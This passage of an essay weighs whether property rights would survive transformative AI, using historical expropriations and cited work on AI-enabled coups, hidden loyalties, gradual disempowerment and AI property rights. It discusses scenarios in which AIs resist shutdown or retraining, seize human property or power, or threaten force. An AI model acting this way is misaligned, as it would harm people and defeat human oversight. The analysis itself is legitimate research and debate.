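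Guive argues in *The case for AI property rights* that the removal made other tribes less willing to trust American offers. The Seminoles of Florida fought their own removal from 1835 to 1842, and some 1,500 American soldiers died, most of them from disease. The United States still went on taking land. The *Encyclopedia of the Great Plains* describes the period after 1812 as a buyer's market, in which officials often got consent by fraud or duress, as when the Lakotas surrendered the Black Hills in 1877.

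### What the old promises did later

When a government takes land by treaty, it leaves a written record of its promises, but for a long time that record did little for the people who had signed. In New Zealand, more than 500 Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840, when Māori outnumbered Europeans by perhaps forty to one. The British Crown guaranteed them possession of their lands. By the 1860s settlers outnumbered Māori. The colonial government fought several tribes and confiscated more than a million hectares, and a court set up in 1865 turned communal land into individual shares that were easier to buy. In 1877 the chief justice called the treaty "a simple nullity". A century later Māori held about 5 per cent of the country.

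In 1975 Parliament created the Waitangi Tribunal to hear claims that the Crown had broken the treaty, though only for breaches from then on. In 1985 it let the tribunal hear claims about breaches since 1840. The tribunal mostly investigates and recommends, and governments then negotiate. In 1998 the South Island tribe Ngāi Tahu accepted an apology and assets worth NZ$170 million, a small fraction of what it had lost by any estimate. Since 1993 the law has barred the tribunal from recommending that the Crown return privately owned land.

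Māori certainly became more powerful, so the treaty may not have been what constrained the government. Between 1945 and 1975 most Māori moved to the cities, where they organised. In 1975 thousands marched the length of the North Island to Parliament, and from 1977 protesters occupied Crown land at Bastion Point in Auckland for 506 days. While Māori had little political weight, for a century, the treaty gave them almost nothing. Yet they were still less than a tenth of the population in 1975, and other New Zealanders could have refused them. The signed promise gave protesters an argument that the majority found hard to answer in the majority's own terms, much as British suffrage campaigners and Swiss women had. When a small party in the governing coalition introduced a bill to redefine the treaty's principles, tens of thousands of people marched against it, and Parliament voted it down in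 April 2025 by 112 to 11.

Protest played a smaller part in the American example. Oklahoma had convicted Jimcy McGirt, a member of the Seminole Nation, of sexual crimes against a child. He argued that the state had no right to try him because federal law barred states from trying Indians for such crimes on a reservation. The crimes took place on land that the United States had promised to the Creek Nation when it removed the Creeks from the Southeast in the 1830s. Congress had divided the Creeks' communal land into private plots around 1900, and nearly everyone assumed that this had ended the reservation. In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020) the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the reservation still existed because Congress had never said it was abolished. "On the far end of the Trail of Tears was a promise," Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote. Lower courts applied the reasoning to other tribes,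 until reservations covered more than 40 per cent of Oklahoma, including most of Tulsa.

The Creeks could not have made the court do this, and the state fought it. Gorsuch, a conservative, seems to have ruled as he did because he thought judges must follow the text of a law until Congress changes it. In Weber's terms, a member of the staff refused a powerful party on grounds of legality. Marshall had done the same in 1832, but this time the state obeyed, and federal prosecutors tried McGirt again.

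The decision was also far easier to obey, because it concerned who could prosecute whom, and no homeowner in Tulsa lost his house. Two years later, after one of the five justices in the majority had died and been replaced, the court let Oklahoma prosecute non-Indians for crimes against Indians on the reservations. In disputes over the land itself, American courts have offered money. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of about $105 million, most of it interest, to the Sioux for the Black Hills. The tribes refused it because they wanted the hills, and the untouched fund has since grown to more than $1 billion.

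Both cases are good evidence that a norm can outlast the power that once backed it, at least on paper, and later come back into use. But they give little reason to think the norm protects the owners in the meantime. The Creeks got their reservation back 113 years after Oklahoma became a state, and by then other people owned most of the land in it.

### Whether other owners take fright

Selective expropriation, in which a ruler takes one group's property and goes on protecting that of others, need not alarm people who are sure they belong to a protected group. When Georgia gave away Cherokee farms by lottery, white farmers entered the lottery rather than selling their own land for fear of losing it next. This case counts against the view that owners' fear that expropriation will spread protects property.

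Germany in the 1930s is the worst case. Jews were less than 1 per cent of the population in 1933 and owned around 100,000 businesses. At first the regime held back where it needed them. In 1933 Hitler agreed to a rescue of the Jewish-owned Tietz department stores, whose collapse would have put some 14,000 people out of work, though the banks soon pushed the family out. Hjalmar Schacht, the economics minister, warned that attacks on Jewish firms would hurt trade and employment. By 1938 Germany had full employment, Schacht had left the ministry, and some 60,000 of the businesses had closed or been sold to non-Jewish owners, usually for far less than they were worth. After the pogrom of November 1938 the government fined German Jews a billion marks and ordered the sale of the remaining businesses.

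Other owners did not panic. Industrial investment in 1938, much of it for rearmament, was higher than before the Depression. The economic historians Christoph Buchheim and Jonas Scherner argue that most industrialists kept real freedom to refuse the government's contracts and to bargain over terms. The regime did rob a few owners who were not Jewish. In 1933 it threatened the aircraft maker Hugo Junkers with a treason trial until he handed over his patents and a majority of his shares. Exchange controls also made it hard to take money out of the country, so owners stayed calm partly because they could not leave. The clearest economic damage came from the removal of Jewish managers. Kilian Huber, Volker Lindenthal and Fabian Waldinger found that firms whose Jewish managers were forced out lost about a tenth of their stock market value, and that the loss lasted for years. These firms were harmed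 by losing people they depended on, rather than by fear spreading among owners.

In August 1972 President Idi Amin of Uganda gave most of the country's Asians, some 50,000 people or more, ninety days to leave. They were about 1 per cent of the population and ran most of its trade and industry. Amin's government handed several thousand of their businesses to soldiers and supporters, many of whom sold the stock and let the shops and factories close. Within months Amin also seized British-owned firms. The economy collapsed for lack of people who could run it before investors had much time to react, so it is difficult to say how much damage fear of seizure did by itself. In the 1990s President Yoweri Museveni, who wanted foreign loans and investment, returned many of the properties to the families that had lost them.

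Amin expelled Uganda's Asians even though the economy depended heavily on them. Dependence therefore protects owners only if the ruler understands what he would lose by removing them and cares about that loss.

*The Politics of Property Rights* (2003), by Stephen Haber, Armando Razo and Noel Maurer, explains why much of Mexican industry survived the revolution that began in 1910, and why some of it grew, through a decade of civil war and several violent changes of government. Oil output rose from under 4 million barrels in 1910 to more than 190 million in 1921. The book argues that investors need a government that will respect their own property, even if it does not respect property in general. A ruler can make that promise believable by giving a share of the profits to a third party, such as generals, local bosses or union leaders. If he then seizes a factory, he also takes income from people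 who can retaliate, such as a general with soldiers.

The arrangement protected owners who had something to share and whose business others could not easily run. Foreign oil companies had wells, tankers and the backing of the United States government. Landowners had none of these advantages, and many lost their estates to peasants and generals. The oil companies lost their protection in 1938, long after the oil boom had ended, when President Lázaro Cárdenas nationalised them.

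In the first section's calculation, contagion stayed at 25 when dependence and resistance fell to zero. These cases suggest that the true figure may be close to zero if the victims are a distinct group. It rises when the group's boundary is unclear, or when a ruler has already moved it.

### Pensioners

Retired people look like a counterexample. They do little paid work and could not resist much, yet nobody is proposing to take their houses. In rich countries, the young also give them a large part of the national income every year, about 8 per cent on average in public pensions alone.

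An obvious reason governments keep paying pensioners is that pensioners vote. In the American election of 2020, 76 per cent of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted, against 51 per cent of those aged 18 to 24. But votes can't be the whole explanation. Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin found that democracies spent about the same on pensions as other countries with similar incomes and shares of old people. Family ties must help too, since a mother whose pension is cut may need her children's money or a room in their home. Still, governments pay childless pensioners as much as parents. Almost everyone also expects to be old one day and so has a reason to protect pensions, whereas white Georgians had no such reason to protect Cherokee property, since none of them expected to become Cherokee.

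Pensioners who lack one of these protections help to show how much each one matters. A British pensioner who retires to Canada or Australia at first gets the same state pension as one who stays at home with the same contributions, but the government never raises it. A woman who left for Canada in 2000 on the full basic pension of £67.50 a week was still getting £67.50 in 2025, when a pensioner in Britain with the same record got £176.45. Until 2024, Britons who had lived abroad for more than fifteen years could not vote, so for almost a decade the government kept paying this woman even though she had no vote and no means of forcing it to pay. It seems to have been following a norm, or at least an administrative habit that nobody saw a reason to break. But this protected only the original sum, which by 2025 was worth 38 per cent of the pension at home. The increases seem to depend on being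 a voter, or on living in the same country as ministers and their parents.

Ephram Nestor came to the United States from Bulgaria in 1913 and paid into Social Security, the public pension scheme, for nineteen years. In 1956 the government deported him because he had been a Communist in the 1930s, and stopped his pension under a law Congress had passed two years earlier. In 1960 the Supreme Court upheld the loss of his pension by five votes to four, reasoning that workers do not acquire a property right in their benefits by paying into the scheme. The ruling applied in principle to every pensioner, but it caused no panic, presumably because very few expected to be deported.

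## Why AI could remove the reasons to respect property

Pensioners are safe partly because working people, whom governments and employers still need, expect to grow old themselves. If machines did the work, most adults would be in the pensioners' position, and the powerful would need almost nobody's labour. Economists call AI that could bring this about transformative. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) defines it as AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people, without human help. Such AI does not exist yet.

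The effect of such AI on property depends on who controls it. A government already has the force to take what it wants, so AI would mainly remove its reasons for holding back. The owners of an AI company have no army, and their wealth consists of shares and contracts that courts enforce, so they would have to capture or replace the state before they could seize much. AI systems might also act on goals that nobody intended to give them.

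| | Government | Owners of an AI company | AI systems with goals of their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs from people today | taxes, officials, soldiers | workers, customers, a state that enforces contracts | chips, electricity, repairs |
| What AI could remove | most of these needs | the need for workers, then for most customers | all of these needs, once machines build and repair machines |
| What might still protect other people's property | law, elections, habit | fear for their own titles | training, or an interest in secure property |

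The last entry is the idea behind proposals by Guive, and by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, to let AI systems own things themselves.

### Work and taxes

In the sum from the first section, the stronger party would lose 60 if the owners stopped working, trading and paying taxes. How far AI reduces that loss depends on whether it replaces people or only helps them. Growiec and colleagues use a standard formula to express the difference. Let H be the amount of thinking work that people do and A the amount that AI does. If each earns roughly what it contributes, and the formula gives both the same weight, people's share of the pay for thinking work is

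H^ω / (H^ω + A^ω).

The exponent ω measures how easily AI can replace people. Suppose AI does 100 times as much thinking work as people do. If ω is −1, production needs both AI and people, and people get 99 per cent of the pay. If ω is 0.5, they get 9 per cent, and if ω is 1, they get 1 per cent.

When ω is negative, additional machines make workers more valuable, as extra hammers would in a workshop with few hands. Workers could therefore be worth more than ever just before machines learn the last tasks that need them. Their bargaining power might then collapse quickly, with little warning for anyone who had judged their security by their wages.

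Some economists doubt the collapse will come. Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right*, wants to derive a labour share of zero from supply and demand rather than assume it. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argues, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, that people will always want some things from other people, such as art, company and conversation. He points out that the share of Americans working in farming fell from 81 per cent in 1810 to about 1 per cent two centuries later, and that the rest found work nobody had imagined. He may be right about jobs, but workers have less protection when others merely enjoy their work than when others depend on it. A billionaire who prefers human singers needs only a few, and can replace any who refuse to sing because thousands of others would like the work.

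Governments need people's money as well as their work. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue, following the historian Charles Tilly, that states extended schooling and political rights largely because they needed taxpayers and soldiers. They expect states funded by taxes on AI profits to behave more like rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can ignore their citizens.

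Kuwait, which gets most of its revenue from oil and charges its citizens no income tax, fits this description fairly well. In May 2024 its emir dissolved the elected parliament, and the government has since stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship, many of them women who had gained it through marriage. But most Kuwaitis have kept their state jobs, subsidies and houses. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one.

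AI would also change whom governments depend on. Fred Block argued that officials protect investors because they need investment. If a handful of AI companies paid most of a country's taxes, its government would have strong reasons to respect those companies' property and weaker reasons to respect everyone else's.

### Soldiers who can refuse

Resistance counted for 30 in the same sum, and much of it came from the ruler's own staff. Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways security forces restrain a government. If it does too much harm to the people its soldiers and police come from, the forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can also refuse orders.

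On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers were visibly reluctant, and 190 members got into the chamber and voted to end martial law. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the members out, but he did not do it. Armed robots programmed to obey the president would probably have cleared the chamber.

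Human soldiers are not always so reluctant. In Beijing in 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators in Tiananmen Square and went to prison for it. Other commanders obeyed, and soldiers killed hundreds of people, possibly more. Refusal protects people only if enough of the staff refuse, and replacing them with machines could remove that chance. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI surveillance might let a state find and stop a protest before it begins.

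With the first section's numbers, the property would be taken if AI removed either dependence or resistance. If dependence fell to zero and resistance stayed at 30, the total cost of taking the property would be 60, well below the gain of 100. If resistance fell to zero and dependence stayed at 60, the cost would be 90, still below the gain.

### A staff that needs no convincing

In Weber's account, a ruler has to convince his staff that he has a right to command, and their belief can limit what he orders. A ruler whose staff were AI systems would not need to persuade them, because an AI system's obedience comes from its training and from whoever controls the computers it runs on. He would still need the loyalty of the engineers and technicians who maintain the systems, at least until other machines could do their work, but he could ignore what everyone else thought of him, including the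 police and the army.

This would bring Weber's limiting case much closer, in which a chief and his staff are allied against helpless subjects and drop even the pretence of legitimacy. Until now chiefs have had to pay for that support, as Didius Julianus paid the Praetorian Guard. Suppose human guards will help a ruler seize property worth 100 if they get 30 of it. Their share removes the resistance, but the ruler would gain only 70 and still lose 90 through dependence, contagion and his own scruples, so he leaves the property alone. Machines need no share, so he would gain 100 less their running costs, and would seize the property if those costs were below 10. On this reckoning, AI increases the ruler's gain from seizure as well as reducing his losses.

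In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power. A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to the leader. Someone at an AI company could build hidden loyalties into systems that others come to trust, including military systems. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems and use them for planning, hacking and weapons design.

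A hidden loyalty, where an army's machines secretly obey one person, is the hardest case to fit into Weber's scheme. The army would be lawful, its commanders would believe in their government, and the public would believe in both, but these beliefs would not restrain that person.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to build AI systems that refuse to help with coups, and want outsiders to check the systems for hidden loyalties. In effect, they want AI systems to act like the staff under what Weber called legal authority, who serve an office and refuse orders that it does not permit. This might work better than relying on soldiers, because a well-designed system would not fear prison or want loot. But a soldier's scruples come from his upbringing and family, so his commander can't easily change them. Whoever controls an AI system can retrain it, so its refusals will protect people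 only if the controller cannot change them in secret.

A comment on *AI-enabled coups* describes a danger to the plotters. Someone who seizes power with AI has to trust it, and can't easily use people to check on it, because most people oppose him. If the systems have goals of their own, he may have seized power for them. Such a ruler depends on machines instead of human followers, which does nothing to protect anyone else's property.

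### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose their protection without anyone intending it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well because they depend on people to function. Voters and consumers steer them deliberately, but their dependence on human labour steers them too, though we hardly notice because it has always been there. As AI takes over more of the work, both influences weaken. Competition encourages this shift, because a company that insists on human managers loses business to one that does not, and a government that keeps people in charge of its defence fears falling behind its rivals.

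These changes could reinforce one another. Companies that gain from automation can spend the proceeds on lobbying for rules that favour it and on persuading the public to accept it. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to help draft and interpret laws, which might become too complicated for people to use. An owner could then have a valid legal title to property but be unable in practice to defend it in court.

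In their more extreme scenario, people might struggle to get necessities in a rich economy because AI businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Suppose, with invented figures, that a family lives on 30,000 a year from its savings and spends 12,000 of it on food, heating and rent. If competition from data centres and robot factories triples those prices, the same necessities cost 36,000, which is more than the family's whole income. The family can no longer afford them, even though nobody has taken its property and the courts have upheld every contract.

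In a related argument from 2024, the AI researcher Beren compares people who own capital to landowners in the Industrial Revolution. Landowners began with most of the wealth and control of politics, but most of the new fortunes went to other people. Beren thinks human owners would likewise lose ground to AI systems that accumulated their own capital. If 1 per cent of human wealth passed to AI systems in each round of investment, people would own less than half of the total after 69 rounds. Beren thinks newcomers' share in past booms was probably above 50 per cent. At 50 per cent, people would own less than 1 per cent after seven rounds.

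British landowners mostly kept their titles through all this, but Parliament, which they no longer controlled, raised the top rate of estate duty from 8 per cent in 1894 to 80 per cent in 1949. Even if a group loses its economic weight peacefully, the rules may change later.

*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption is questionable because AI companies rely on power grids, courts and chip factories, which need a functioning society. If institutions decayed badly enough, AI development might stall, and people would become useful again. But this would protect people only if the decay came before machines could run the grids, courts and factories themselves.

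### *Capital in the 22nd Century*

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), considers who would own what after full automation. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, when tools such as hammers lost value as they became more plentiful than the workers who could use them. Once robots can use the tools, they argue, nothing will stop the richest from pulling further ahead.

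Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. It is probably well over 0.9 for shares in public companies, since the richest 1 per cent of households own 54 per cent of the shares that households hold. If nearly all income came from capital, the coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Since the rich usually save more and earn higher returns, they expect inequality to keep growing unless governments cooperate across borders to tax capital heavily.

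Within days, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz listed the forecast's assumptions in *Dos Capital*. People have to remain the main owners of capital and make sensible decisions about it, and everyone has to respect private property indefinitely, whatever its scale. He thought the conclusion was "basic math" if these assumptions held, but he saw no reason to expect them to hold. He quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who compared human titles to a claim of ownership written in crayon and waved at the sea. Thompson also found it odd that AI with such abilities would stay under human control and the property law of 2025.

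Jan Kulveit, who led the work on gradual disempowerment, has raised the same objection. He points out that a property right is often just a record in a database run by a state or a company. The right matters only while someone is able and willing to enforce it, so an economist who assumes secure property is also assuming something about who governs and who controls the weapons.

The criticism is partly unfair to Trammell and Patel, who say they are only exploring what follows if Piketty's model holds. They mention that a robotic army would make revolutions easier to suppress, and they warn against assuming that democracy will survive by default. Their main proposal is for governments to take much of the richest people's property, so they don't treat property as sacred. They think this should become easier "as long as democracy lasts", because governments would no longer need to reward hard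 work and because people see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages.

Still, both their forecast and their remedy depend on a state that enforces rules against the owners of the machines. Trammell and Patel give a reason to think ordinary people could keep control of such a state. They argue that power may come from being necessary for production or from being able to destroy, and that AI may spread the ability to destroy, for example by making it easier to engineer a virus. They hope societies can arrange for everyone to have enough power to demand a say, but not enough to destroy the world. They compare this to going to the gym, which replaced some of the exercise people used to get at work.

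Kulveit replied that viruses threaten people much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. He added that if the threat did work, it would make a large free population a danger that the state would want to reduce. His reply seems right to me about viruses, but it is weaker against the broader idea of deliberately sharing power, for instance by spreading ownership of the robots or control over the army. People have to arrange this while they are still needed, because afterwards those in control would have little reason to agree.

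### How far people are still needed

Growiec and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that AI's economic effects beyond narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing had so far been "disappointing". They blame slow adoption and the time firms need to reorganize. They also cite a 2025 study that found AI development lowers labour's share of income in European regions.

Labour has received about 60 per cent of national income in the United States for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. Capital's share in American business outside farming has recently risen to as much as 44 per cent, according to Trammell and Patel, which still leaves workers more than half. These businesses would stop within days if their employees stayed at home.

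Governments need people at least as much. Russia and Ukraine have fought much of their war with drones, yet both have had to put hundreds of thousands of people in uniform. Growiec and colleagues think physical work may take longer to automate than mental work. If so, a government might stop needing accountants and lawyers some years before it stopped needing soldiers and police, many of whom would have unemployed relatives. During those years, the beliefs of the soldiers and police would matter a great deal.

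Forecasts of when full automation might arrive vary widely. Trammell and Patel cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose combined answers gave a 25 per cent chance that machines would be able to do all human work by 2058, with a median date just after 2100. The survey predates much of AI's recent progress, and other forecasters expect full automation far sooner.

### Having the means but no motive

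The argument from lost dependence shows that powerful people or machines could take other people's property and lose little by it, but not that they would want to. India, for example, could easily occupy North Sentinel Island but leaves it alone.

Trammell and Patel inadvertently offer some reassurance. They expect the very rich of an automated world to have no interest in the million or so family houses around Kansas City, which are no use for building robots or computers. Anyone rich enough to take them all could build better ones. The gain from taking an ordinary house might therefore shrink along with the drawbacks of taking it.

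Even a ruler who didn't want people's property for himself might violate their property rights out of fear, as Kulveit's reply about viruses implies. If he saw the population as a threat, he might restrict people's money, movement and equipment. Competition could also lead a government to violate property rights. In an arms race, it might clear a town for a power station because it expected its rival to do the same.

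The gain from taking land could also rise long after its owners had lost their leverage. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources earn roughly 5 per cent of the world's income today, and they think the share may stay low for a long time. A buyer can get more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana for about $411,000, the price of a typical American house. But Trammell and Patel expect land to become much more valuable if solar panels and robot factories begin to fill the planet, and the robots' owners would then want the ranchers' land.

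## Whether respect for property could last without dependence

The ranchers might still keep their land if something other than their usefulness protected it. In the first section's calculation, the two costs left once the stronger party no longer needed or feared anyone were contagion, at 25, and the norm cost, at 5. People who think property could survive advanced AI dispute different parts of that calculation. Some expect contagion to be large, and some expect people to still have something to sell. Others think a vastly richer economy would make the gain from taking property trivial, or that engineers could give machines a norm cost of their own.

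### Fear of being next

Guive Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers, wants the law to let AI systems earn wages and own property. He accepts that people might eventually contribute nothing and live off their investments. He thinks AIs would still respect their property, because any AI that saw people lose everything would have to worry that it was next. Even an AI that kept its property would have less to buy, since others would stop working and investing. The same reasoning could restrain a few human magnates who owned the machines.

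Assadi's example is Alaska, whose total wealth, excluding federal property, he puts at roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and Alaskans could not win the war that followed. Assadi grants that other Americans care about Alaskans, but thinks they hold back mainly because nobody's property would look safe afterwards. His example of general seizure is War Communism, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned grain from 1918 to 1921. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he said that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent.

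The Russian figures partly reflect a civil war. The Bolsheviks also robbed the peasants who grew the food, and peasants who expect to lose their grain plant less of it. Robbing people who produce nothing would not reduce the harvest. Filan raised this with Assadi, suggesting that AIs could distinguish owners who do useful work from owners who do none. Assadi replied that every AI will be obsolete one day and will want to keep what it has saved, so a rule that lets others rob the useless is bad for "anyone who's planning to retire".

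Filan then imagined AIs so advanced that they would never become obsolete. Assadi thought the weaker AIs would still be frightened and might refuse to work for the same wages. Filan pointed out that the strongest AIs could run copies of themselves on the weaker ones' computers. Assadi answered that computers are easier to wreck than land, so the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy theirs. By this point the weaker AIs are defending themselves by force, and people are safe only if those AIs see an attack on people as a threat to themselves.

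Even a small fear of losing its own property could stop an AI from helping to seize people's. Suppose people own 1 per cent of everything, and the AIs could seize that share and divide it in proportion to what each already holds. Each AI's wealth would grow by about 1 per cent. An AI that cared only about its expected wealth would refuse if it thought the seizure raised its own chance of losing everything by more than about one percentage point.

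Past selective expropriations suggest that even this much fear may be missing when the victims are clearly a separate group. White Georgians entered the lottery for Cherokee farms, and German industrialists kept investing while the regime robbed Jewish owners. Assadi cites Martin Niemöller, the Lutheran pastor who at first supported Hitler. Niemöller turned against the regime when it began to target Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. His fear came when the regime widened its targets, which was too late to help the people it had targeted from the start.

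A case from early modern Portugal supports Assadi better. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, quote the historian Pieter Emmer on the Inquisition, which took all the assets of the merchants it condemned as secret Jews. Foreign merchants could not collect debts from a man in the Inquisition's prison, and they could not tell who would be arrested next, so they grew reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchants. AIs that had lent heavily to people would have a similar reason to object to a seizure of those people's property, though the AIs carrying it out could promise to repay the lenders.

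The answer therefore depends on whether AIs would see people as a separate group. *on owning galaxies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AIs might respect one another's property under an arrangement that doesn't include people, much as countries keep treaties because war would be worse for them. Assadi lists a rule that protects only AIs as one of the exceptions that would defeat his argument. He thinks such a rule is unlikely if many kinds of AI spend years working alongside people in companies, because disputes would then be between mixed groups of AIs and people. He also thinks denying AIs rights would sharpen the line between AIs and people.

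His other exceptions concern the AIs' strength. A single AI might outgrow the rest of the world so fast that it needed no economy and had no other owner to alarm. Assadi puts the chance of the rapid self-improvement that could produce such an AI at only 5 to 10 per cent, partly because the supply of chips would stay fixed while it happened. Or AIs might become so good at making binding agreements that they no longer needed property rights to protect them from each other. He doubts this, because each AI would still have secrets, and even an AI that two parties built together to enforce a deal could contain a back door.

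Assadi adds that conquerors have seldom taken everything. Some Indian princes kept their lands under British rule, and the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility. But he told Filan that the Spanish allowed this because it made Mexico easier to run. He also described how the adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded the Mongols to tax the northern Chinese rather than turn their fields into pasture. In both cases the conquerors needed something from the conquered, so we can't infer from either how they would have treated people they had no use for.

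Filan also worried that this restraint could break down if each AI had a 0.5 per cent chance of robbing people and one robbery made the next more tempting. With 139 such AIs acting independently, at least one robbery would be more likely than not. Assadi conceded that this was "somewhat concerning" and hoped that AIs would police each other. He put the risk of human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10 per cent if governments follow his advice, and perhaps twice that if they don't. His argument relies on AIs' fear of each other instead of their dependence on the owners, and it doesn't require any AI to believe that people are entitled to what they own.

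### Peace through trade

Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, want AIs to have the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Under present law, a company may switch off or retrain an AI whose goals differ from its own, so a capable AI with such goals has reason to resist, and people have reason to strike first. In their model, which uses illustrative payoffs, each side gets 3,000 if both hold back and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

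No contract could fix this directly, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. But courts can enforce ordinary sales. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and each side would gain 3.

| | AIs attack | AIs trade |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | people 5,000, AIs 0 |
| People trade | people 0, AIs 5,000 | 3 each, every time they trade |

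After 1,667 exchanges each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking. Salib and Goldstein ignore impatience, and say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges. But a party can be so impatient that no number of exchanges is enough. If d now stands for the weight a party gives to the next exchange, the sum used earlier for ambassadors makes all future trade worth 3/(1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only when d is above 0.9994. With one exchange a day, this means valuing next year's gains at about 80 per cent of this year's or more, which is not hard to satisfy. Even a patient side would still attack if it expected an attack, since it would then get 1,000 instead of nothing, so each side must also trust the other to want peace.

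The argument depends on people having something to sell. Once they had sold all their land and minerals, they would have only their work, which Salib and Goldstein argue could keep its value even if AIs did every task better. Suppose a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could prepare her tax return in half an hour, while an accountant would need an hour and charge $300. The lawyer hires the accountant because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Similarly, an AI might pay people to look after its computers so that it could do more valuable work.

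The lawyer runs short of time, but an AI can copy itself, so it is more likely to run short of chips or electricity. If chips are scarce, people are useful, since they don't need chips to live. If energy is scarce, they are a burden, because keeping a person alive and working uses energy that the AI could put to better use. Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would then have an incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve. Albrecht, in *You are not a horse*, notes that if AI were a perfect substitute for human labour, any cost advantage would drive people out of work entirely, but thinks the whole argument depends on assuming that it will be one.

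People's work could also lose most of its value but not all of it. If an AI traded once a day and gained 0.03 from each exchange instead of 3, it would have to value next year's gains at about 99.8 per cent of this year's for peace to benefit it more than attack. The incentive for peace would weaken gradually as people became less useful.

Trade would protect property by keeping each side dependent on the other. This protection also relies on a rough balance of power. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs the rights to copy themselves freely, to improve themselves and to keep their workings private, because a sudden gain in strength could make attacking worthwhile again. Their evidence that commerce discourages violence is also limited to cases where both sides had something to offer. Indian towns with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less conflict between the two communities.

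People would also have to be willing to grant the rights. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* compares AIs without rights to serfs, and cites an estimate that abolishing serfdom raised Russia's output by nearly 18 per cent. It argues that even if free AIs consumed half of everything, faster growth would eventually leave people better off. If the economy grew by 5 per cent a year instead of 3, people would be better off after about 36 years, provided they still had their half by then. But a small elite that profits from unfree labour can preserve it for a long time, as the article acknowledges, and AI companies would be in that position.

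### Restraint at a low price

India leaves North Sentinel Island alone partly because it gives up almost nothing by doing so. If AI made its owners enormously rich, they might feel that they gave up just as little by leaving other people's houses and savings alone. A weak scruple would then be enough to protect that property, even if the AI's owners neither needed nor feared the people it belonged to.

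The first section's sum can show how weak. Suppose every doubling of wealth is worth the same to a person, however rich he already is. Suppose also that a ruler starts with as much as everyone else's property put together, so that taking it would double his wealth, and count that gain as 100. In general,

gain = 100 × log₂(1 + others' property / his own).

When he is 1,000 times as rich as everyone else combined, taking their property adds a tenth of 1 per cent to his wealth, and the gain is about 0.14. A norm cost of 5 stops him once he is 29 times as rich, even if contagion is zero. Without any scruple he would still take the property, because the gain is small but positive. This is the only one of the four arguments in which belief in what is rightful restrains him without need or fear.

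A scruple against taking property would protect only holdings that stay small relative to the economy. If people own a tenth of everything through their shares, and the shares grow with the economy, the gain from taking them stays at about 15 no matter how rich everyone becomes. A scruple weighted at 5 on the same scale would protect people's houses but not their shares.

Land could grow in value in the same way. Suppose a fifth of people's property is land, and the ruler's wealth and land prices both grow a thousandfold. The gain from taking everything is then about 26, because he needs the ground and the sunlight that falls on it for his factories and solar panels. India's pressure on Great Nicobar follows the same logic.

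A ruler's reluctance to take from others may also shrink. Weber wrote that fortunate people want to believe that others deserve less. If this belief halved a ruler's reluctance, he would have to be 58 times as rich as everyone else before the remaining reluctance held him back. If he persuaded himself that others deserved nothing, no amount of wealth would be enough. The argument also would not apply to an AI that wanted as much as possible of some product, such as steel, since the last tonne would be worth as much to it as the first.

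The treatment of farm animals gives some evidence of whether people protect a group when doing so is cheap. Salib and Goldstein point out that factory farming is legal and common, even though many animals can suffer, and that shoppers will pay only a little to prevent it. Rich countries could probably treat these animals much better for a small fraction of their income. The comparison is imperfect because animals have never owned property that anyone recognised as theirs, while people who take over an economy from human owners would at least start out believing that those owners had rights.

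Dwarkesh Patel uses taxes to make a version of the argument. He says Americans on six-figure incomes hand roughly a fifth of their pay to the old, though few would voluntarily give that much to a 70-year-old stranger. They pay because evading the tax or emigrating would be more trouble. He thinks AIs might support people for the same reason, as long as the rate was not ruinous. AIs could easily afford such a tax, but taxpayers pay a government that can punish them, and people would need to control a state strong enough to collect the tax from AIs. One reader replied to Patel that groups which lost their economic power have rarely kept their political power, and gave the European aristocracy as an example.

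### Norms built into machines

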